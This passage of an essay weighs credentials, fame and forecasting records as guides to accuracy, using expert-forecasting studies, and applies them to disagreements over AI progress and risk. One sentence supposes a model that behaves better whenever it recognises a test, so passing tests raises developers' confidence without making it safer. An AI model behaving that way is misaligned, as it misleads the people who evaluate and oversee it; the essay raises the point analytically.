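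Participants largely agreed about who the experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their peers' ratings of them was 0.85, although in some workshops most participants were strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. Peer ratings correlated more strongly with years of experience (0.49 to 0.84) than with publications (−0.12 to 0.59).

These ratings were much less useful for predicting who would be right. The table gives the correlation between status and error in each workshop. A negative number means people with higher status tended to make smaller errors.

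| Workshop | People | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine, Melbourne | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity, Christchurch | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that status is a poor guide to performance. But five of the six final correlations favour high status, and the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the risk analysts' correlation fell just short. Combining the six final results, with more weight on the larger workshops, gives a correlation of −0.18 and a 95% confidence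 interval from −0.36 to 0.01. The best estimate is that status helped a little, though it may not have helped at all.

Such a small correlation helps little in choosing between two experts. If status and accuracy both roughly follow bell curves, the higher-status expert in a random pair will be the more accurate one about 56% of the time. Averaging was a better strategy, since the group's average answer after discussion was about as accurate as the most highly regarded participant's, or more so, except among the risk analysts, where that person did slightly better.

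### Professors forecasting an experiment

A larger study, *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016), tested how well academics could predict the results of an experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair of presses. The experiment compared 18 ways of encouraging them, including cash for every 100 points, donations to charity and comparisons with other people. The academics saw the average score for three of these treatments and predicted it for the other fifteen. The 208 who gave complete forecasts were mostly economists and psychologists interested in behaviour.

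Full professors were no more accurate than assistant professors, and if anything slightly less so. PhD students did at least as well as the academics. Researchers with more citations did worse when DellaVigna and Pope looked at citations alone, but the effect was no longer significant once they controlled for rank and field. In the 2018 journal version, DellaVigna and Pope report only that none of these credentials correlated with accuracy.

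Having written a paper on a treatment's subject, such as charitable giving, didn't help either. The sample was large enough for DellaVigna and Pope to rule out an improvement of more than 8 points, about 5% of the average error. Eminent professors didn't seem to complete the survey any faster or less carefully than their juniors, so being too busy to concentrate probably doesn't explain why they did badly.

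As in the workshops, averaging forecasts helped more than picking the right person. An individual academic's forecasts were off by 169 points on average. The mean of all 208 forecasts was off by about 94 and beat 96% of the individuals. The mean forecast of five randomly chosen academics was off by 114, so most of the gain came from the first few extra forecasts.

The academics had predicted that the fifteen most cited participants would do better than the rest and that PhD students would do worse. But the most cited participants did slightly worse, if anything, and the students did as well as more senior academics. This weakens one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, appraisals by other experts. Researchers who recommend a distinguished colleague's forecast may be relying on the same credentials that a layperson can see, and overrating them in the same way.

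### Evidence from other fields

The best evidence that eminence predicts accuracy comes from cancer research. For *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman asked 138 established researchers and 58 trainees whether independent teams could reproduce the results of published mouse experiments. Benjamin and colleagues measured eminence with the h-index, which is 20 for someone with 20 papers that each have at least 20 citations. On average, researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five repeats with results by the time of publication found one.

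The established researchers' mean Brier score was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Those with a higher h-index gave lower probabilities and so scored better, but the correlation between h-index and forecast was only −0.15. Specialist knowledge seemed to make forecasts less accurate. Forecasts by researchers whom Benjamin and colleagues had recruited because they studied the experiment's topic scored 0.44, compared with 0.38 for the others.

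All five replications failed, so anyone who was pessimistic about everything would have looked skilful. Eminent researchers may have learned from experience that published results often don't hold up, or they may just be harder to impress. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a set of experiments in which some replications succeeded.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) later analysed a much larger collection, with 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects posted on a public platform between 2020 and 2024. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the project's field made no difference. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. *Stability of Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2022) found that results varied less between demographic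 groups than experts had expected, and that assuming no variation at all gave excellent predictions.

Burgman has reported a similar pattern from a five-year experiment he took part in with US intelligence, according to the University of Melbourne's *Harnessing the power of experts*. Five groups worked independently, and all of them found that experience, publications and status did not predict who would judge an unknown fact well, and that only past performance on similar questions did.

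There is much less evidence about prize-winners. The closest comparison is probably the fifteen most cited academics in the key-pressing study, but that group is too small to show that eminence makes forecasts worse. A later section covers individual prize-winners who were badly wrong.

### Fame

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting predictions about politics and economics, some 82,000 from 284 experts according to Marquette Law School. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election. Marquette quotes Tetlock's conclusion that it made "virtually no difference" whether participants had doctorates, many years of experience or access to classified information.

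CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reported that fame was the only characteristic that consistently separated accurate experts from inaccurate ones, with the more famous experts performing worse. Tetlock traced this to how they thought. He called experts who explained everything with one grand theory hedgehogs, and those who drew on many ideas and conceded points to the other side foxes. Foxes were more accurate but were less entertaining media guests. In Tetlock (2006), *Expert political judgment*, the correlation between balanced thinking and staying out of the limelight is 0.28, so many well-known experts must have been balanced thinkers. He adds that the influence probably runs both ways, since overconfident people attract reporters and also seek them out.

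Tetlock's *The problem with punditry* reports that optimists and pessimists both overestimated the likelihood of the scenarios they predicted. The "boomsters" gave rosy scenarios an average probability of 65%, and 15% happened. The "doomsters" gave bleak scenarios 70%, and 12% happened. The doomsters were predicting events such as the break-up of Canada or Belgium, so their failures don't show that warnings about AI are wrong. But the results suggest that confident commentators on either side of the AI dispute deserve less trust than their prominence implies, since reporters have an incentive to prefer them.

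This finding applies better to some well-known AI researchers than to others. A commentator who became famous for bold predictions resembles the people Tetlock had in mind. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were eminent for their research before they were widely known to the public, so their fame is weaker evidence of overconfidence. But the media still choose which of their statements to repeat.

### When experience produces good judgement

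Some experts clearly do have better judgement than beginners. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 article, tried to explain which ones. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, and Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was impressively good. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions that skilled intuition requires:

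- The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues about what will happen.
- The person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, which means repeated practice with good feedback.

An experienced nurse on a newborn ward can sometimes recognize an infection before blood tests detect it, because infections produce early signs and the nurse has seen many sick babies and learned what happened to them. People who pick shares also get plenty of practice, but if public information reliably showed which shares would rise, their prices would already have risen. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting in the same category as share-picking. They say Tetlock's experts failed because large historical developments are too complex to predict.

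Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Each case made him more confident, so confidence is poor evidence of skill, even in an experienced professional.

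Comparisons between professions fit this account. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about expertise because they had studied different kinds of task. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, his review found good evidence of skill among astronomers, chess masters, test pilots, livestock judges, grain inspectors and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The successful professions mostly deal with stable things and get clear feedback, while the others mostly predict what people will do.

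Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were good at some parts of their work and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. An auditor may be excellent at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise report that people who perform better in one area rarely carry that advantage over to another. Whether someone is an expert on AI is therefore too broad a question, and a reader needs to know which judgements about AI that person has had a chance to practise.

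### Which AI questions allow practice?

AI researchers can learn to predict the result of a training run. A common measure of a language model is its loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss tends to fall in a regular way as developers add computing power and data, and a small run can give a result within hours or days. Someone who has planned hundreds of runs and checked each result has therefore practiced in a regular environment with good feedback. The largest runs offer less practice because they are expensive and rare, and predicting what a model will be able to do is harder than predicting its loss. Still, an experienced researcher's hunch on such questions deserves real weight.

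Forecasting takeoff speed is very different, because nobody has had a chance to learn which early signs distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one. Takeoff speed also depends on how companies, investors and governments respond, so forecasting it resembles the political forecasting that Tetlock's experts got wrong. Twenty years of training neural networks teaches a researcher about some of the inputs, such as how long experiments take, but gives no practice at forecasting the outcome. For the same reason, the fact that AI researchers with two decades in the field are less concerned isn't good evidence that the danger is small.

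Alignment includes questions with quick feedback and questions without it. Researchers can quickly find out whether a training change stops a current model from cheating on a particular test, and can improve their judgement by trying many changes. They can't yet find out whether the same method would work on a system far more capable than they are. Feedback from current models could even mislead them. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its developers may grow more confident with each test it passes, even though it has become no safer.

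Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but experts can also predict well by calculation. Astronomers can answer Goldman's question about an eclipse in 2130 because the theory they use has passed many other tests. We could trust a forecast of takeoff speed for the same reason if it followed from a well-tested model of how adding researchers and computing power affects AI research. If Conitzer is right, no such model exists yet. Until one does, an expert's argument about takeoff may be worth reading closely, but the expert's seniority gives little extra reason to believe it.

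### Were the experts too similar?

Defenders of credentials can point out that almost everyone in these studies was already qualified. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. If knowledge strongly affects accuracy but a study includes only knowledgeable people, the remaining differences in knowledge are small and luck hides their effect. When r is the correlation in the whole population, and u is the group's spread of knowledge as a fraction of the population's spread, a standard formula gives the correlation within the group:

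ur ÷ √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If knowledge and accuracy have a correlation of 0.5 in the general population, and experts vary only a third as much in knowledge as that population does, the correlation among experts will be 0.19, about the size of the combined result from the six workshops. A weak link among experts is therefore compatible with a strong one in the population. Short tests make the link look even weaker, because luck has a large effect on scores over five or ten questions.

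Burgman and colleagues' data show range restriction. In the Christchurch and frog biology workshops, every participant had a relevant postgraduate qualification, and the correlation between qualifications and peer ratings fell almost to zero. But participants had between 0 and 50 years of relevant experience and between 0 and 270 publications, so a large effect of either on accuracy should have been easier to see.

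Range restriction also matters less to the AI dispute than it seems. A reader deciding whether to believe Hinton or LeCun is choosing between two people at the top of the same field, not comparing either with a random member of the public. Many of the colleagues who disagree with them are at the top of the field too. The relevant correlation is therefore the weak one among qualified people. Credentials can help a reader decide whose opinions to consider, but they are nearly useless for choosing among those opinions.

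The case for using them in that first step is fairly strong. In the key-pressing experiment, the average errors of the online workers who made forecasts were more than 50% larger than the academics', and business students also did significantly worse. LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock's experts outperformed undergraduates, though they did no better than professionals forecasting outside their own specialities. Some knowledge of a subject evidently helps, but additional knowledge soon stops improving forecasts.

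In the key-pressing experiment, academics were better than laypeople only at forecasting magnitudes. Laypeople ranked the treatments by effectiveness as well as academics did, and the online workers' average forecast ranked them better than the academics' average (a rank correlation of 0.95 against 0.83). The laypeople's main mistake was that they generally guessed scores that were too low. The AI dispute is largely about magnitudes, such as how many years a takeoff would last or how probable a catastrophe is, so a layperson shouldn't assume their numbers are as good as a researcher's. But the academics had seen three real results from the same experiment before they made their forecasts, and nobody has comparable results from an AI takeoff.

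### Discovering and predicting

Another defence of credentials is that these tests measured the wrong skill. Fields give awards for discoveries, and a scientist can make a great discovery by pursuing an idea that will probably fail. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure of each of ten unlikely ideas, and one of them works. That success might transform the field and win its highest prize, but the ten predictions have a Brier score of 0.73, almost three times as bad as answering 50% every time. The stubborn confidence that keeps someone working on an unpopular idea for decades may be valuable to science even if it makes them a bad forecaster.

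This defence explains why a brilliant scientist can be a mediocre forecaster, and it gives readers a reason to listen to the scientist's ideas but not to adopt the scientist's probabilities. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock says that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures, even though they are not very good at forecasting. Similarly, Hinton might be the right person to identify a way AI could escape human control, and LeCun to identify a limit of language models, even if neither is a good judge of how likely these are to matter.

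Citations may not be a reliable measure of skill at experiments. If highly cited scientists ran experiments more carefully, we might expect them to find larger effects when they repeated earlier work. *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, an analysis of 100 replications of five studies, found no link between the replicators' h-index and the size of the effects they found. Repeating someone else's experiment is a different task from inventing a new method, so great discoverers may still have better judgement about which new methods will work. That could give them an edge on the parts of the AI dispute that depend on future discoveries, such as whether an alternative to language models will succeed. A record of which methods they backed, and how confidently, might show whether they have that edge, though their citation counts and prizes do not.

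## What does a forecasting track record show?

Most of Tetlock's experts forecast badly, but a few people predict political and economic events well year after year. The best evidence comes from a contest that US intelligence agencies funded between 2011 and 2015. Its results are a good reason to give more weight to people with strong records. But telling skill from luck can take a hundred or more separate predictions, and probably few commentators on AI have put that many in writing.

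### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, gave five university teams the same questions and scored their probabilities. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2014), there were more than 200 questions, on subjects from the price of Brent crude oil to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited volunteers from around the world and won easily. Its best method of combining their forecasts gave a probability on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. That figure slightly overstates the method's skill, because it counts a question open for three months about ninety times, including the last days, when the answer is often obvious.

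Each year the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. The superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years running, across hundreds of questions, as Mellers and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. Some decline would be expected, because a top score usually owes something to luck, so the best performers of one year tend to do less well in the next (regression to the mean).

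Skill must partly explain the superforecasters' results, but the project had also given them able teammates and a title to live up to. Mellers and colleagues credit ability and thinking style, forecasting skills, motivation and a stimulating environment, and conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". A commentator with an equally good record but no such team will probably decline more in accuracy.

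IARPA's next tournament, in 2018 and 2019, gives a better idea of how much a record can predict. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, split each season's questions into an earlier and a later half and correlated people's accuracy on the two. Among 326 volunteers in 2018, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40, depending on the measure of accuracy. Among 547 paid participants in 2019, it was 0.54 on the simplest measure and 0.60 on one that also allowed for how early people forecast. The 2019 participants answered an average of 55 questions each, compared with 14 in 2018, so luck probably affected their scores less.

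These correlations imply that top forecasters' scores will fall considerably toward the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% are on average 2.4 standard deviations better than the typical forecaster. With a correlation of 0.4, they would be only about one standard deviation better the next time, or around the 83rd percentile. With a correlation of 0.6, they would be around the 93rd. A strong record is therefore a reason to expect above-average accuracy, but not a repeat of the same performance.

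Himmelstein and colleagues also tested the volunteers before the 2018 season. Scores on reasoning tests correlated at about 0.2 with accuracy, and willingness to argue against one's own beliefs correlated nearly as strongly. Political knowledge correlated at only about 0.1, although the quiz measured it unreliably. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of the original tournament, had pointed to the same traits.

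Once 20 questions had closed, people's past scores predicted their later accuracy better than any of these traits did, though the scores clearly improved the researchers' statistical model only after about 60 had closed. Until 40 had closed, the number of forecasts people made was a better predictor than their scores. That number partly reflects how often they revised their forecasts, so frequent updating is a useful sign when someone has too few results to judge.

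### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

According to a much-repeated claim, superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had access to classified information. The figure goes back to a leak that a *Washington Post* columnist published in 2013, and people usually cite an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues to support it. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech and Yagudin (2022) found that the Goldstein paper doesn't justify the claim.

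Goldstein's team compared the analysts with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions. The tournament's version of the Brier score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5. The analysts scored 0.23 and the project's best method scored 0.15, about 35% lower. But the two groups combined their forecasts differently. The analysts used an internal prediction market, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price is the group's forecast. The project's method gave more weight to people with better past accuracy, more expertise and better test results, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%.

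That last step makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If several people each say 70% for separate reasons, their combined reasons may justify a higher figure. Squaring the odds, for example, raises 70% (7 to 3) to 84% (49 to 9). This can make the group's forecast much more accurate without making any member better at forecasting.

The project also ran its own prediction market, which allows a fairer comparison. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), written for the US think tank IFP, Leech and Yagudin compared like with like and put the amateurs' advantage at 10%, which was not statistically significant. A plain average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the famous gap therefore probably came from how the project combined its forecasts.

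We also can't use the paper to judge superforecasters in particular. After readers questioned the first version of Leech and Yagudin's review, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that Goldstein's study had no group consisting only of superforecasters. Christian Ruhl, who has co-written a paper on forecasting in government, replied to the review that another problem is that analysts chose which questions to answer, and outsiders don't know whether they kept to their own subjects.

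This is weak evidence that good forecasters beat domain experts on the experts' own subjects, though it is still impressive that amateurs using public information did about as well as professionals with access to secrets. A better test covered 217 questions about infectious diseases. IFP reports that experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the experts' average, and that experts who also had forecasting experience did best. The experts had volunteered, so they may have been better at forecasting than most of their colleagues.

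For a reader choosing whom to believe about AI, that result suggests looking for researchers who have also made many scored forecasts. A superforecaster's disagreement isn't enough reason to dismiss an expert. Forecasters can also miss things that specialists see. On 18 February 2022, days before the battle for Kyiv began, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city. US intelligence had been warning of an invasion since December.

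### How long must a record be?

Suppose two people forecast the same set of questions. On each question, one of them gets a better Brier score than the other, and the average of these differences is the gap between them. The number of independent questions it takes to show that the gap isn't luck is roughly

n = (1.96 × s ÷ d)²

where d is the true gap, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level. If s is 0.2, a gap of 0.05 takes about 62 questions and a gap of 0.02 takes about 384.

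Even this many questions would be too few to detect a gap reliably. With 62 questions and a true gap of 0.05, luck will push the measured gap below the threshold about half the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to comparing language models, includes another term in its formula to set the chance of detecting a real difference. For an 80% chance, 1.96 becomes 2.80, which roughly doubles the number of questions needed.

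| True gap in Brier score | Questions for a 50% chance of detecting it | Questions for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62 | 126 |
| 0.02 | 384 | 785 |
| 0.01 | 1,537 | 3,140 |

A 0.02 difference in score can separate excellent forecasters from good ones. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes an early comparison in which superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101.

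A standard deviation of 0.2 is realistic for two people who usually disagree by about 20 percentage points. If one says 50% and the other says 70%, the second person scores 0.16 better when the event happens and 0.24 worse when it doesn't. If such events happen half the time, the second person scores 0.04 worse on average, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.2. It would therefore take about 96 questions to have even a 50% chance of detecting a forecaster who is wrong by 20 points every time.

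Smaller errors are even harder to detect. MacKay (2025) shows in *Who has the best probabilities?* that missing the true probability by ten points worsens a forecaster's score by only 0.01 on average. But when two people's forecasts differ by about ten points, the gap between their average scores on 100 questions has to exceed 0.02 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. A hundred questions would therefore usually be too few to show which of them was right.

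Small contests can be almost useless for ranking people. Seventeen people took part in a forecasting tournament for public health practitioners in England, and nine of them returned for a second. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* reports hardly any correlation between their results in the two. The nine might still have differed in skill, since the tournaments may have been too small to reveal a difference.

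The calculation also assumes that both people answered the same questions. MacKay argues that scores from different sets of events can't be compared fairly, because some sets are easier to predict. For example, a sceptic might say every year that some AI breakthrough has a 1% chance of happening that year, and it happens in the twentieth. The sceptic's Brier score over the twenty years is 0.049, which looks better than the superforecasters' 0.081. But someone who said 5% every year would have scored 0.048. Both scores are good mainly because nothing happened for nineteen years, and they are almost the same even though the estimates differed by a factor of five.

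### Many predictions, one bet

The sample sizes above are for independent questions, but predictions about AI are often far from independent. Suppose someone predicted in 2020 that AI would reach twenty milestones, such as passing particular exams and writing working software, sooner than most researchers expected. If progress on all of them depended on whether larger models kept improving, the predictions would mostly succeed or fail together, so twenty correct predictions may show only that the forecaster was right about larger models.

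Suppose, as an extreme case, that a single trend decided all twenty results and was equally likely to be fast or slow. A person with no insight who always said "faster" would have had a 50% chance of a perfect record. A perfect record would therefore have a likelihood ratio of at most 2 in favour of real insight, however many predictions it contained. If the twenty results were instead independent, and a guesser had an even chance on each, a perfect record could have a likelihood ratio of about a million.

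Real questions fall between these extremes, but even a weak correlation greatly reduces how much evidence they provide. By the formula for the effective number of experts, 62 questions whose results have a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones. Tournaments reduce the problem by covering many unrelated subjects. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus also gives some questions less weight when their answers are likely to be connected.

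A track record is more informative when it includes correct predictions that don't just follow from the overall pace of AI progress. Someone who expected fast progress overall but correctly named several abilities that would arrive late has more than one independent success. So does a sceptic who correctly named the tasks on which AI would improve quickly. If all of a person's successes are in the direction they always predict, it is safer to count them as one or two.

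### Records outside tournaments

Most well-known commentators make their predictions in essays, interviews and social media posts, where nobody scores them for accuracy. Many of these predictions are too vague to check. For example, "AI will transform science within a few years" could count as correct in almost any plausible future, because its author can decide afterwards what "transform" meant.

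Anyone who wants to score such statements has to guess what probability the author had in mind, and the guess may depend more on the reader than on the author. One study compared the US analysts' prediction market with ordinary intelligence reports by asking five other analysts to turn the reports' conclusions into probabilities. In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) found a correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of these readers' own forecasts and the accuracy of the forecasts they inferred from the reports. There were only five readers, but the result suggests that the reports looked more accurate when better forecasters interpreted them. A fan and a critic who score the same person's old essays can easily reach opposite verdicts.

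Leaving out probabilities also makes forecasts less informative. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from the geopolitical tournament to match common verbal expressions, including ones that intelligence analysts are supposed to use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Someone who only says "likely" leaves out part of what they know, and can deny having been wrong when the event doesn't happen.

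Informal records are less reliable because forecasters and their admirers repeat the successful predictions and forget the failed ones. A list of fifteen correct predictions is impressive if the forecaster made twenty in all but not if they made sixty, so a reader needs to know the total.

Even a complete and accurate track record can mislead if people notice the forecaster only because of that record. Suppose 1,000 commentators each make ten predictions by tossing a coin. There is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, and reporters will want to interview that person. To avoid this problem, evaluators can select forecasters on one set of questions and test them on another, as the Good Judgment Project did when it followed its superforecasters into later years. Metaculus does the same with AI systems, selecting the best ten on some questions and comparing them with human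 professionals on others.

The hope of standing out can also distort forecasts. MacKay notes that when a contest has a single prize, people in second or third place have a reason to gamble on probabilities more extreme than the ones they believe. Public commentary is similar, since a bold prediction that comes true can make someone famous, while most failed predictions attract little attention. That would help explain why the most famous experts Tetlock studied were among the least accurate.

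A single informal prediction can still be good evidence if it was specific, dated and surprising. Suppose most researchers gave an event a 10% chance and a dissenter gave it 60%. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio in favour of the dissenter's probability is 6. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.44, so the dissenter loses some credibility. A prediction that nearly everyone made hardly changes the odds, whether or not it comes true. These ratios hold only if the reader picked the prediction before knowing the outcome, which is rarely true of the predictions people quote.

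### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now have records comparable to those of the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about politics, economics and current events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions.

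In *Not So Fast*, the company Good Judgment objected that some questions could be answered from sports or climate records and that AI systems might be copying prediction market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but there is some support for its point about copying. Forecasters could see the current price on market questions, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters beat that price after a correction for the number of comparisons. Those forecasters include both the superforecasters' median forecast and Cassi AI's system, so the similar scores of these two on market questions are weak evidence of equal skill.

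In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, ten human professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which was nowhere near significant (p = 0.935; Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the AI systems can't copy them. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of that size is like giving the correct answer a 50% chance when the other side gives it 49.9%. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, which is like 50% against 41%. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system in the summer contest, though luck affects the order more in a ranking with so many competitors.

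## Which groups have forecast AI progress best?

Superforecasters earned their records mostly on politics and economics. Almost every group that has made numerical forecasts of AI progress since 2022 has underestimated it. Superforecasters made the largest errors at first, and AI researchers made somewhat smaller ones. The leaders of AI companies have tended to overestimate it, but by one informal comparison their forecasts were closer than either group's.

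### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though other accounts reverse the two numbers. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts, because the institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

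Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion barely moved either side. A later section covers those long-run estimates. The tournament also included questions about the next few years, and by mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172.

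The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores from a forecasting tournament in September 2025, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. It found that superforecasters were about as accurate overall as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as the bottom 3% of participants.

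Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which would put it ahead of roughly 84% of them if scores follow a bell curve. There was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

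The two groups differed in accuracy on AI. Four of the outcomes were AI systems' results on difficult tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

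| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Well-calibrated forecasters' surprises should go in both directions, but all four of these went the same way for both groups. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying those ratios would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' probabilities. But all four depended heavily on how quickly language models improved, so it is safer to treat them as little more than one result, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 2 to 4.

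The climate questions are a reason to be cautious about the experts' lead. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have understood something the superforecasters missed, or specialists may generally expect their own technology to advance quickly, in which case they will look insightful whenever it does.

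### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 specialists in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the computer scientists and economists are professors, many of them at leading universities. AI Impacts has surveyed far more researchers, but a fixed panel makes it easier to see who changed their mind and whether they were right to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the same reason for using a fixed panel.

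Professional background made little difference to the forecasts. The institute compared each kind of expert with every other kind on each question, and 32 of the 408 comparisons were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about 20. Field and colleagues, by contrast, found in interviews that academics were more sceptical than laboratory staff. The two findings may be compatible, because only 20 of LEAP's industry members work at one of five leading AI companies, and most of LEAP's questions concern near-term results rather than explosive growth.

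The differences between experts and superforecasters were also small. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts, and the public expected less than either. Several of the forecasts already have outcomes, most of which the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) collected in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

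| Measure | Median or typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the December 2025 survey |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
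| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

FrontierMath consists of problems like those a mathematics PhD student might spend several days solving. Murphy and colleagues found that only 23% of experts expected AI to score 90% on it by 2030. AI passed that level more than three years before that deadline.

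The missed forecast on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, is harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that the median expert's forecast for 2030 came true within weeks. But a reader of that report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. Each extra problem adds almost seven percentage points to the score, so luck could account for some of the jump. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025, so the forecasts were probably too low even if the 33% was lucky.

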